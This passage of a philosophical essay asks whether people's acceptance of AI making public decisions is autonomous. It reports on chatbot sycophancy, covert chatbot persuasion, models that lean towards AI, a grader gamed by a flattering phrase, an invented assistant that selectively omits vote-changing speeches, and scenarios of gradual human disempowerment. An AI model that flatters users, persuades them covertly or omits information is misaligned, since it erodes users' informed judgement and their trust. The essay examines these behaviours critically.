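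Aboodi also has to explain cases without a manipulator, such as Natalie's storm and the brain tumour in Mele's example, which suggest that manipulation isn't the only thing that makes a change of values inauthentic. Aboodi could answer that storms and tumours bypass people's judgement completely, whereas the doctor thinks about every patient. That distinction is reasonable, but it makes authenticity depend on whether judgement was bypassed, and software can bypass judgement to some degree without anyone intending it. For example, the order of a list may affect which treatment a tired doctor considers first.

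White (2024), in *Automated Influence and Value Collapse*, rejects the common argument that automated influence harms people by controlling them, partly because of the evidence on the effectiveness of targeted advertising. White is more concerned with how it affects their values. This supports Buijsman and colleagues' choice of subject, though a theory of authenticity still needs a criterion for which changes are bad.

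### The charge of cultural bias

Aboodi's other objection is that concern about inauthenticity and autonomy is peculiar to WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) cultures. Buijsman and colleagues had argued almost the opposite, that people from other cultures are especially likely to pick up values from language models that don't fit their identity. They cite evidence that these models mostly reflect American values.

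The objection could mean that people elsewhere care less about whether their values are authentically their own. This empirical claim would need evidence from many cultures about how people react when they learn that something has changed their values without their noticing. Even if the claim is true, these people may object to such changes for other reasons. A grandfather might be upset that a chatbot has made his grandchildren put their careers before their parents, and describe this as a loss of respect or a break with tradition without mentioning authenticity.

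His objection differs somewhat from that of Buijsman and colleagues, because he would be just as upset if his grandchildren had thought carefully and embraced their new priorities, which a procedural theory would then count as their own. To answer Aboodi, Buijsman and colleagues need people outside WEIRD cultures who object to how the change happened as well as to its result. The Pirzadi women whom Narayan describes might be an example. They value seclusion partly for the standing it gives them among other Muslim women, so their reasons are far from individualistic. They might still resent finding that an assistant had gradually talked them out of seclusion.

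If the objection is instead that authenticity matters only where people already believe in it, Aboodi needs a further argument, because an idea that developed in one part of the world may still apply elsewhere.

The charge may have more force against the proposed remedies. An assistant that keeps asking users what they personally want teaches them to treat personal wants as the right basis for a decision. Someone who thinks her family should decide whom she marries might feel that the question itself pushes her towards a different way of life. The same applies to the view in *Who's in Charge?* that everyone must discover their values for themselves, which draws on an American psychotherapist's ideas.

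### Designs meant to support reflection

Buijsman and colleagues propose "positive friction", which means interrupting users during a task to make them think. The cancer ward's software might ask the doctor every few months to rank comfort and survival, then show her how her ranking compares with her recent decisions. They expect friction to make people more aware of their values and so better able to accept or reject a change in them, but they say researchers still need to test how well it works. Awareness alone may not be enough, since telling people about the bank's interest made no difference in the experiment with two investment funds.

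They also suggest systems that adapt to each user's values, so that the user doesn't have to change. This might help users whose cultures the models represent poorly, but it could easily turn into flattery. *Who's in Charge?* found that chatbots most often distorted beliefs by agreeing too readily with what the user already thought. Personalisation also gives the company a detailed picture of each user. *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors* (Lang, 2025) responds to Matthieu Queloz's warning that powerful actors could use such advisers to manipulate the people who rely on them.

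There is better evidence on how to divide work between people and AI. In a Swedish study of breast cancer screening, one radiologist and one AI system examined each scan independently, and either could refer the patient for more tests. This arrangement detected cancer better than the usual pair of radiologists and took less of radiologists' time. By contrast, one study found that when consultants had a language model write the first draft of a report, the quality of their problem-solving fell by 23 per cent. Buijsman and colleagues conclude that people should have tasks of their own rather than just correct an AI system's output. The studies measured performance, not authenticity, but someone who forms a view before seeing the system's can at least compare the two. In the farming trial, though, many of the analysts who had already taken a side abandoned it when the agent disagreed.

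Koralus (2025), in *The philosophic turn for AI agents*, wants assistants to behave more like Socrates, who questioned people to help them examine their own beliefs. He argues that people who face complex decisions without AI may be too overwhelmed to act effectively, which he calls a loss of agency. If they rely on AI systems that frame their choices for them, they lose autonomy. In a speech published by the Institute for Ethics in AI (2026), he called this dilemma the central problem in deciding what to build with AI. An assistant that helps people inquire is supposed to avoid both losses by making a hard decision manageable and leaving the conclusion to the user.

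Koralus's case for such assistants is philosophical and needs experimental support. Questions can steer people too. If Ana's assistant asked whether she really wanted to spend another Tuesday evening in the town hall, it would in effect be recommending the automated system. Asking what she used to get out of speaking, and whether any resident had changed a vote that month, would give her a better chance to examine her preference, though somebody would still have to choose those questions.

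Training an assistant to support reflection also requires a way to measure how well it does so. *Who's in Charge?* reports that its AI grader sometimes gave different ratings to answers with identical advice because one of them added a phrase like "but you know best". A company that trained on such ratings might get an assistant that adds the phrase and changes nothing else. Researchers could run a better test by following users of different assistants for several months, then showing them how their values had changed and recording whether they had noticed the changes and whether they approved of them. Their approval would be easier to interpret if someone other than the assistant described the changes to them.

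## A public that comes to accept a smaller say

When one resident stops going to budget meetings, the town hardly changes. If most residents of most towns stopped going, people could lose a good deal of influence without anyone taking it from them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how this might happen to whole societies. The title refers to humans losing influence over the economy, culture and the state in small steps, with no AI system seizing power.

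Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons why institutions serve people as well as they do. People steer institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company, and institutions depend on people's cooperation. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, all of whom can refuse to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may matter more than the deliberate steering, and that people overlook it because they have never seen a society without it. They argue that the dependence would fade if AI systems came to do most of the work, and they compare this with states that live on oil revenue, which need less tax from their citizens and so have less reason to listen to them.

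Each step has an ordinary motive, and none requires a plot by AI systems or anyone else. A company that lets AI choose its suppliers may outpace one that waits for a manager to choose. A government may have AI draft its laws because this is quicker and cheaper. Young people may not train for work they expect a machine to do soon, which makes it easier to hand that work to machines. Attempts to protect people can move the problem elsewhere. For example, if the state supports everyone who has lost a job, it gains economic power over people whose taxes it no longer needs.

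The outcome most like Ana's is what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. People might be richer and safer, and still vote, while politicians rely on AI systems to tell them which laws to pass and even what existing laws mean. In absolute disempowerment, people would struggle to meet their basic needs. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such scenarios assume AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose influence. A public that objected early enough might interrupt that improvement.

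Whether the public would object depends on what it wants, and AI may affect that too. Kulveit and colleagues judge an institution's alignment with people by how far it gives them what they want. They acknowledge in a footnote that culture shapes people's wants as well as reflecting them. So if AI-made films, news and conversation led people to want less say, governments could become better aligned by this measure while people lost influence. Kulveit and colleagues reply that one can still examine how cultural patterns affect human welfare. That is reasonable, but it replaces the question of what people want with that of what is good for them, which procedural theories of autonomy try not to rely on.

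### What people say they would hand over

Most Americans say they don't want AI to make important decisions about people. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* describes a survey from summer 2026, and YouGov (2026) asked about trust in AI that spring. Rasmussen Reports' *41% of Young Voters Would Give Artificial Intelligence Government Power* (2025), a poll of younger voters, found much more support for handing public policy over to AI.

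| What people would accept | Who answered | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI making the final decision, without supervision, on hiring, loans, college admission, parole or medical priority | 5,154 US adults | Under 10% |
| AI assisting with hiring decisions | The same | 34% |
| AI assisting with parole decisions | The same | 26% |
| AI making ethical decisions (trust it "a great deal" or "a fair amount") | 1,099 US adult citizens | 23% |
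| An advanced AI system controlling most public policy decisions | 1,496 likely US voters under 40 | 41% |

The last figure looks out of place, but the question was unusual. According to The Washington Times (2025), the pollsters asked people whether they would take power away from most human lawmakers if AI continued to improve. The Heartland Institute, a free-market group that sponsored the poll, took the answers as a sign that young voters think the current system is failing them. Someone who would replace Congress with AI may therefore not be accepting a smaller say, because they may think they have almost none now. Sharyl Attkisson's *(POLL) 41% of young voters say they’d give AI government power* (2025) reports that 49 per cent opposed the proposal, most of them strongly.

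Wider use of AI has not so far brought wider trust. Rutgers found that between late 2024 and August 2026, the share of Americans who had used a major AI tool rose from 50 to 72 per cent, but the share confident that AI acts in the public interest stayed at about 46 per cent. Democrats' confidence fell by 12 points while Republicans' rose by 11, so confidence may depend more on politics than on experience with the tools. The survey also gives evidence about competence. Among daily users, 82 per cent said they understood the basics of how AI works, but they judged only 49 per cent of a set of statements about it correctly, against 48 per cent for all respondents.

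Some people also want a human involved for reasons other than accuracy. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that most Americans would want a person to help read medical scans even if an AI tool had proved more accurate. And people who like the idea of AI in government may not vote for it. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) cites an older survey in which 25 per cent favoured letting AI make important decisions about running their country. But support for an "AI mayor" candidate in Tama, a Tokyo suburb of 150,000 people, fell from one election to the next, and the candidate got 516 votes in 2022. Tama's voters may have had other reasons to dislike that candidate.

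All of this except the Tama result concerns what people say. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) notes that most research measures people's intentions or self-reported behavior, and that researchers seldom observe people relying on AI for a decision that matters. Someone who tells a pollster that AI should have no part in parole decisions may still ask a chatbot whether to end a marriage.

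### Whether using AI makes people more willing

No published experiment seems to have tested whether talking with AI makes people more willing to let AI make public decisions. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) used hypothetical scenarios to study what people would hand over to AI in everyday life. It left for later work the question of whether people keep the same limits after delegation has gone well or badly.

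The most closely related experiments concern personal matters. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people to recall a recent emotional experience and say whether they would rather share it with a chatbot or a human participant. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to a five-minute conversation with one or the other, and afterwards asked which they would choose next time. Of those who had talked with AI, 70.1 per cent chose AI, compared with 45.5 per cent of those who had talked with a person.

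Shi and colleagues conclude that talking with AI makes people more willing to choose it again, but their figures for how many people in each group wanted AI at the start may support a different emphasis.

| Assigned partner | Chose AI before talking | Chose AI for next time | Change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 67.7% | 70.1% | +2.4 |
| Another person | 62.2% | 45.5% | −16.7 |

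Most of the gap came from people who talked with a stranger and found the conversation better than they had feared and the stranger less judgemental than they had expected. If something similar is true of public life, Ana's preference may come as much from no longer meeting her neighbours as from anything the assistant told her.

A longer study does show AI use drawing people towards AI. Shi and colleagues, working with OpenAI, had 981 people talk with ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The share who would choose AI for discussing personal issues rose from 25.4 to 31.9 per cent, while the share who would choose a human fell from 82.1 to 76.5 per cent. (People could choose both.) Willingness to choose AI rose by 11.6 points among people assigned to personal topics and 9.5 points among those who talked about anything they liked, but it hardly changed among those assigned to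 impersonal topics. Daily use alone therefore did not make people more willing to confide in AI. Being willing to confide in a chatbot also falls well short of being willing to let it make decisions.

People can like an adviser without following its advice. In the experiment reported in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided how much of a £97 lottery prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another person and some with nobody. Participants preferred the AI's advice, but neither kind of advice changed how much they chose to give.

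Chatbots can, however, change people's opinions about chatbots. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, recruited 4,088 Americans and had most of them discuss policy proposals with one of six language models. Half of the twelve topics were about how chatbots should behave, such as how human-like they should be and which sources they should use. Of the people who discussed those topics, 44 per cent said the conversation had changed their views. Ratings on those topics moved by an average of 1.3 points on a scale from 0 to 10, though some of that is probably people answering the same question differently the second time. None of the topics was whether AI should govern, but chatbots that can shift opinion on how they should behave might also shift opinion on how much they should decide.

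### Ana's case with the details filled in

Applying the tests of autonomy requires facts that no survey collects, but an invented case can supply them. Suppose the town's meetings stayed open and Ana could have gone to any of them. The assistant gave reasons for its monthly recommendation, and everything in its summaries was true, but the summaries left out every speech that had changed a vote. The company that sold the assistant had promised complete summaries, and Ana never learned about the omissions. In the third year, she thought the matter over, concluded that speaking was pointless, and decided she was glad to leave the budget to the automated system.

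On Frankfurt's theory, the preference is her own because she endorses it without reservation. It would not be her own if she also had a lasting wish to be the kind of resident who still went.

Colburn would probably find covert influence here. Ana thinks speaking is pointless because the summaries left out the speeches that worked, and if she knew this, she could not go on thinking so for that reason. If her free evenings were enough to explain her preference, she could learn about the omissions and still keep it, and Colburn would not object.

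The preference is hers on Mele's account of autonomy, even if the omissions bypassed her capacity for informed reflection, because she could still lose it by going to a meeting. That would change if three years of summaries had left her unable to care about the budget again, whatever she saw at a meeting.

Christman's test depends on how she would react to an adequate account of what happened. She might be furious with the company, but the preference is still hers if, each time she thought about it, she would recognise the change as part of her own life, say, because her children are small and she likes being at home. If she would instead keep feeling that somebody had talked her out of being the citizen she was, the preference is not hers.

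Enoch would conclude that her preference is not fully autonomous, because the company wronged her by breaking its promise and its omissions shaped what she now wants. That conclusion would change if complete summaries would have led her to the same preference.

Among the substantive theorists, Oshana would have little objection as long as Ana keeps real power over the important choices in her life. Oshana would object if Ana depended on a service that could be cut in the budget and had no way to regain a say in the decision. Stoljar would ask whether Ana had absorbed a false norm, such as the idea that women are bad at managing public money. Benson's verdict would depend on whether Ana still trusts her own judgement about the town.

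These theorists disagree, but each verdict depends on facts that an investigator could in principle discover. In other versions of the story, the theories would not yield a verdict even if the investigator knew everything about Ana's past.

### No step large enough to object to

Suppose the summaries are complete after all. Each month the assistant makes an honest recommendation, and the idea's familiarity sways Ana very slightly, as a neighbour's remark might. Nothing in any single month would count as manipulation under the theories. Yet after thirty-six months Ana, who used to speak at every meeting, no longer wants to.

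A month-by-month argument that Ana's final preference is her own is unreliable. It assumes that if her attitude was her own at the start of a month, and nothing in that month undermined her autonomy, then her attitude was still her own at the end, and it repeats this step for all thirty-six months. The same reasoning would show that a heap of sand stays a heap however many grains one removes, since no single grain makes the difference. But rejecting the argument means either naming the month in which Ana lost her autonomy, which seems absurd, or saying that she lost it by degrees.

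Enoch and De Marco both allow for degrees. Cavalli, in *How To Protect Human Autonomy In An Age Of AI*, puts autonomy on a scale from 0, complete determination, to 1, self-determination, and says a person's place on it shifts constantly with circumstances. None of them explains how to add up thirty-six tiny reductions. The effects on opinion may not accumulate steadily either. The covert chatbot that Velez and colleagues tested shifted opinion by 0.034 standard deviations in eight weeks. At that rate, the shift would reach about 0.66 after three years, nearly twice the effect of their single open conversation. But people who heard more of the covert arguments were no more persuaded, so the total might level off well below that.

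A theorist could instead judge the three years as a single process. That process engaged Ana's judgement by giving her reasons and bypassed it by making the recommendation familiar, and Mele's account does not specify how much of each is acceptable. Christman's verdict could again depend on whether Ana heard her history truthfully described as thirty-six harmless conversations or, just as truthfully, as one recommendation repeated until she agreed with it.

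### Honest arguments in a different order

Now suppose Ana hears the best case for the automated system and the best case against it, both honest. Her willingness to hand over the budget starts at 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. The case for the system moves her halfway from her current position to 100, and the case against it moves her halfway from her current position to 0.

| Order | After the first case | After the second case |
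|---|---|---|
| For the system, then against | 75 | 37.5 |
| Against the system, then for | 25 | 62.5 |

She hears the same arguments and responds to them in the same way, but their order determines which side of the middle she ends up on. A perfect reasoner would weigh all the evidence together and reach the same conclusion in either order. Few people reason like that, so under a theory that required it, hardly anyone would be autonomous.

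The later argument has the advantage in this example, but in ordinary life the earlier one may have it, because it can affect whether a person hears the later one at all. If the assistant persuades Ana in January and she stops going to meetings, she won't hear the resident whose February speech would have changed her mind.

Neither order involves a lie or a hidden aim, and neither bypasses Ana's judgement. Frankfurt would accept whichever preference she came to endorse. Colburn has no clear ground for objecting, because Ana could know that the order had mattered and still think the system better, though perhaps she should be less confident. Christman comes closest to an answer, since he requires that reflection give similar results in a variety of conditions. If those conditions include hearing the arguments again in another order, Ana fails his test, as would many people on many subjects.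 If they don't, she passes whichever order she heard, even though the two orders lead her to opposite preferences.

One could look for a standard outside Ana's own reactions. Hewitt and colleagues compare the effect of chatbots with that of deliberative polls, in which randomly chosen citizens receive balanced information, discuss it in small groups and question competing experts. They found the language models tended to shift opinion in the same direction as the polls had. This is mildly reassuring about the models, but the finding is about averages. If half the residents heard the arguments in one order and half in the other, the average could stay at 50 while the order determined what each resident thought. Hewitt and colleagues also say that people may reach similar opinions in very different ways.

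### When the assistant also helps her reflect

Ana might ask the assistant to explain how she came to prefer the automated system and to help her decide whether she really does. The same software would then have recommended the system, explained how her preference formed and chosen the questions she uses to test that preference.

Language models seem to have leanings about AI. Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, asked eleven models for ranked lists of five recommendations about investments, studies, careers and new businesses. The questions did not mention AI, but AI appeared in 75 per cent of the lists, usually in first place. This could be good advice, since nobody knows how often AI ought to appear, so the researchers also had the models estimate the salaries of real jobs. Changing only the job title to one related to AI raised the estimate by about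 10 per cent, while the actual salaries of the matched AI jobs were less than 3 per cent higher.

These experiments did not concern public decisions, and the leaning may not extend to them. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) compared what models said about algorithms and human experts with which of the two they chose to delegate to, and found no consistent bias. But if Ana asks a second company's assistant, it may share the leaning, because Trabelsi and colleagues found that all eleven models, from several developers, overestimated salaries for AI jobs by more than salaries for similar jobs. A neighbour who disagrees with Ana, or the minutes of the meetings, would be a more independent check.

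Christman's test excludes distorted reflection, but it is unclear whether a helper who favors one answer distorts it. If not, a preference can pass the test because the assistant that produced it also guided the reflection. If such a helper always distorts reflection, the test would also exclude Ana's reflection with her sister or her priest. A better rule might be that the helper must not be the source of the preference, though that would keep parents from helping their children think about almost anything.

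Colburn's theory has less trouble here, because whether Ana's preference would survive her knowing its explanation is a fact about her that doesn't depend on who tells her. But she still has to learn the explanation from somebody. If she learns everything about the town from the assistant, she may have no way to find out whether her preference passes Colburn's test.

### Whether losing a say to AI wrongs anyone

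Applying Enoch's criterion requires knowing whether an injustice shaped the preference. A broken promise about the summaries is clearly an injustice. If the assistant was honest and the town came to rely more on the automated system, the residents still have a smaller say, but people disagree about whether that wrongs them.

Someone who values public participation for its results will see nothing wrong if the automated budgets are better. Someone else may think that people are entitled to a part in making decisions that bind them, in which case even an excellent budget could wrong Ana. Ruan cites work on that side, including an argument by Beckman, Hultin Rosenberg and Jebari that efficiency can't substitute for democratic legitimacy, and one by Maas that unaccountable machine-learning power is a form of domination.

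The question is harder when the change is gradual, because there may be no culprit. The councillors consult the system a little more each year, the company sells a product that the town wants, and the residents stay at home. There could still be an injustice, since Enoch blames a whole social order, rather than any one person, for the self-starving woman's preference. But his account requires an entitlement that somebody or something violated. The drift wrongs the residents if they are entitled to actual influence. But if they are entitled only to a fair opportunity to exert it, and the town hall stayed open to them, perhaps nobody wronged Ana.

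Kulveit and colleagues can't supply the missing premise, because they explicitly leave aside whether present institutions are just. Asking whether the residents accept the arrangement wouldn't help either. Pettigrew's circularity objection applies, since the autonomy of their acceptance is itself in doubt. And even if nobody wronged Ana, her preference might not be autonomous, because injustice is only one of the defects that Enoch recognises.

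### Someone raised with the assistant

Ana once wanted a say, so we can compare what she wants now with what she wanted then. Her son Leo has asked the assistant about everything since he learned to talk. At twenty, he thinks speaking at a budget meeting would be as odd as advising a pilot on how to land. He never lost an option he had wanted, and he had no earlier values to erase. When the influence began, he had hardly any capacity to assess it, so there was little capacity to bypass.

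There is no uninfluenced version of Leo to compare him with. Cavalli quotes the philosopher Cornelius Castoriadis, who called autonomy outside all external influence "a philosophical fantasy". A child brought up without AI doesn't choose his first values either, because he gets them from parents and teachers.

If values are a person's own only when an earlier self chose them, the first self could never have any. Robert Noggle responds in *Autonomy and the Paradox of Self-Creation* (2005) that a self forms gradually during childhood. Its first stable values need no approval from an earlier self, because they make up the self that will later do the approving. On this view, Leo's indifference to public decisions could be as much his own as Ana's old enthusiasm was hers. But the same seems to be true of a girl whose upbringing made her proud of a subordinate place. Noggle's account therefore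 explains how anyone can have values of their own, but it doesn't distinguish good upbringings from bad ones.

In *Moral Responsibility, Authenticity, and Education* (2008), Stefaan Cuypers and Ishtiyaque Haji argue for a forward-looking standard, on which the authenticity of a small child's values depends on whether instilling them leaves the child able to become a responsible adult. Parents may, and probably must, instil some values to make that possible, but they should not instil any in a way that would prevent it, for instance by making a value impossible to question later. Leo's upbringing would do well by this standard if the assistant taught him to check its answers and argue with them, and badly if the answers came so easily that he never learned to reach one himself. He could also be able to question his view of budget meetings but never have had a reason to.

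Mele considers the first actions for which a child is responsible. In his example, Mickey is a kind little boy and Mike is a rascal. Manipulators replace Mike's values with Mickey's overnight, and the next morning both boys are kind to a playmate. Mele is strongly inclined to say that Mike is not responsible for his kindness. McKenna, writing about a similar pair, replies that which values a child starts with is "just dumb luck," so how the child got them can't matter.

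Mele then reverses the case. If the manipulators gave Mickey the rascal's values and he gleefully did something unkind, it would seem unfair to blame him. Part of the reason is that Mickey had already learned from the consequences of his actions and adjusted his behaviour, so he had some small control over the values he lost. This suggests asking how often Leo made small decisions and saw how they turned out. An assistant that settled every quarrel and prevented every mistake would have given him fewer chances to do so than parents who sometimes let things go wrong.

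McKenna suggests that the content of a young child's first values matters more than their source, because some values are so objectionable that they impair moral agency. For children, that would bring back the restrictions on content that procedural theories reject for adults. Such restrictions probably wouldn't affect Leo. Many decent and thoughtful adults believe that budgets are best left to a capable system, and that belief doesn't prevent a person from understanding moral reasons.

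These accounts therefore don't clearly settle whether Leo's acceptance is autonomous. Cuypers and Haji's may be the most useful in practice, since parents and designers can apply it while the child is still growing up and they can still intervene.

### From each resident's acceptance to the town's

Even if the preferences of Ana and everyone else who stopped going are their own under every theory, it doesn't follow that the town has accepted the result.

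In a simple example, a hundred residents attend the meetings, and the council will abolish the meetings if attendance falls below twenty. Each resident values a free evening at 2 and the survival of the meetings at 10. Anyone who stays at home gains 2 and loses nothing, because the other ninety-nine keep the meetings going. If everyone reasons this way, the meetings end, and each resident has gained 2 and lost 10. They may all have decided freely, on accurate information and by their own values, yet none of them chose to end the meetings or would have chosen to.

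The residents could accept the larger loss only if they considered it as a whole. The council could hold a referendum on handing the budget to the automated system. If 70 per cent voted for it after a proper debate, the council could fairly say that the town had decided. That claim would be weaker if most voters had consulted assistants with the same leaning, because their agreement would partly reflect one source.

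Even as part of a well-informed majority, Ana can surrender only her own share of influence over the budget, not her neighbour's. Majorities overrule minorities all the time, for example when a town repairs the library instead of the pool, but the people who wanted the pool can try again next year. A vote that permanently removed the budget from public control would deny that chance to them and to Leo's generation. So it matters a great deal whether residents can reverse the decision, and Kulveit and colleagues fear a loss that nobody could reverse. Part of that loss would happen even if nobody accepted it, because a referendum can preserve people's right to vote but can't make the state need their work or their taxes.

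People need not be made to take part. If nearly everyone in a town understood the arrangement, could undo it, and still preferred to leave the budget alone, it would be paternalistic to press them to attend meetings for their own good. Ana's acceptance is a good reason for the council to stop asking her to come, but it does not justify closing the meetings to the neighbour who still reads the whole budget.
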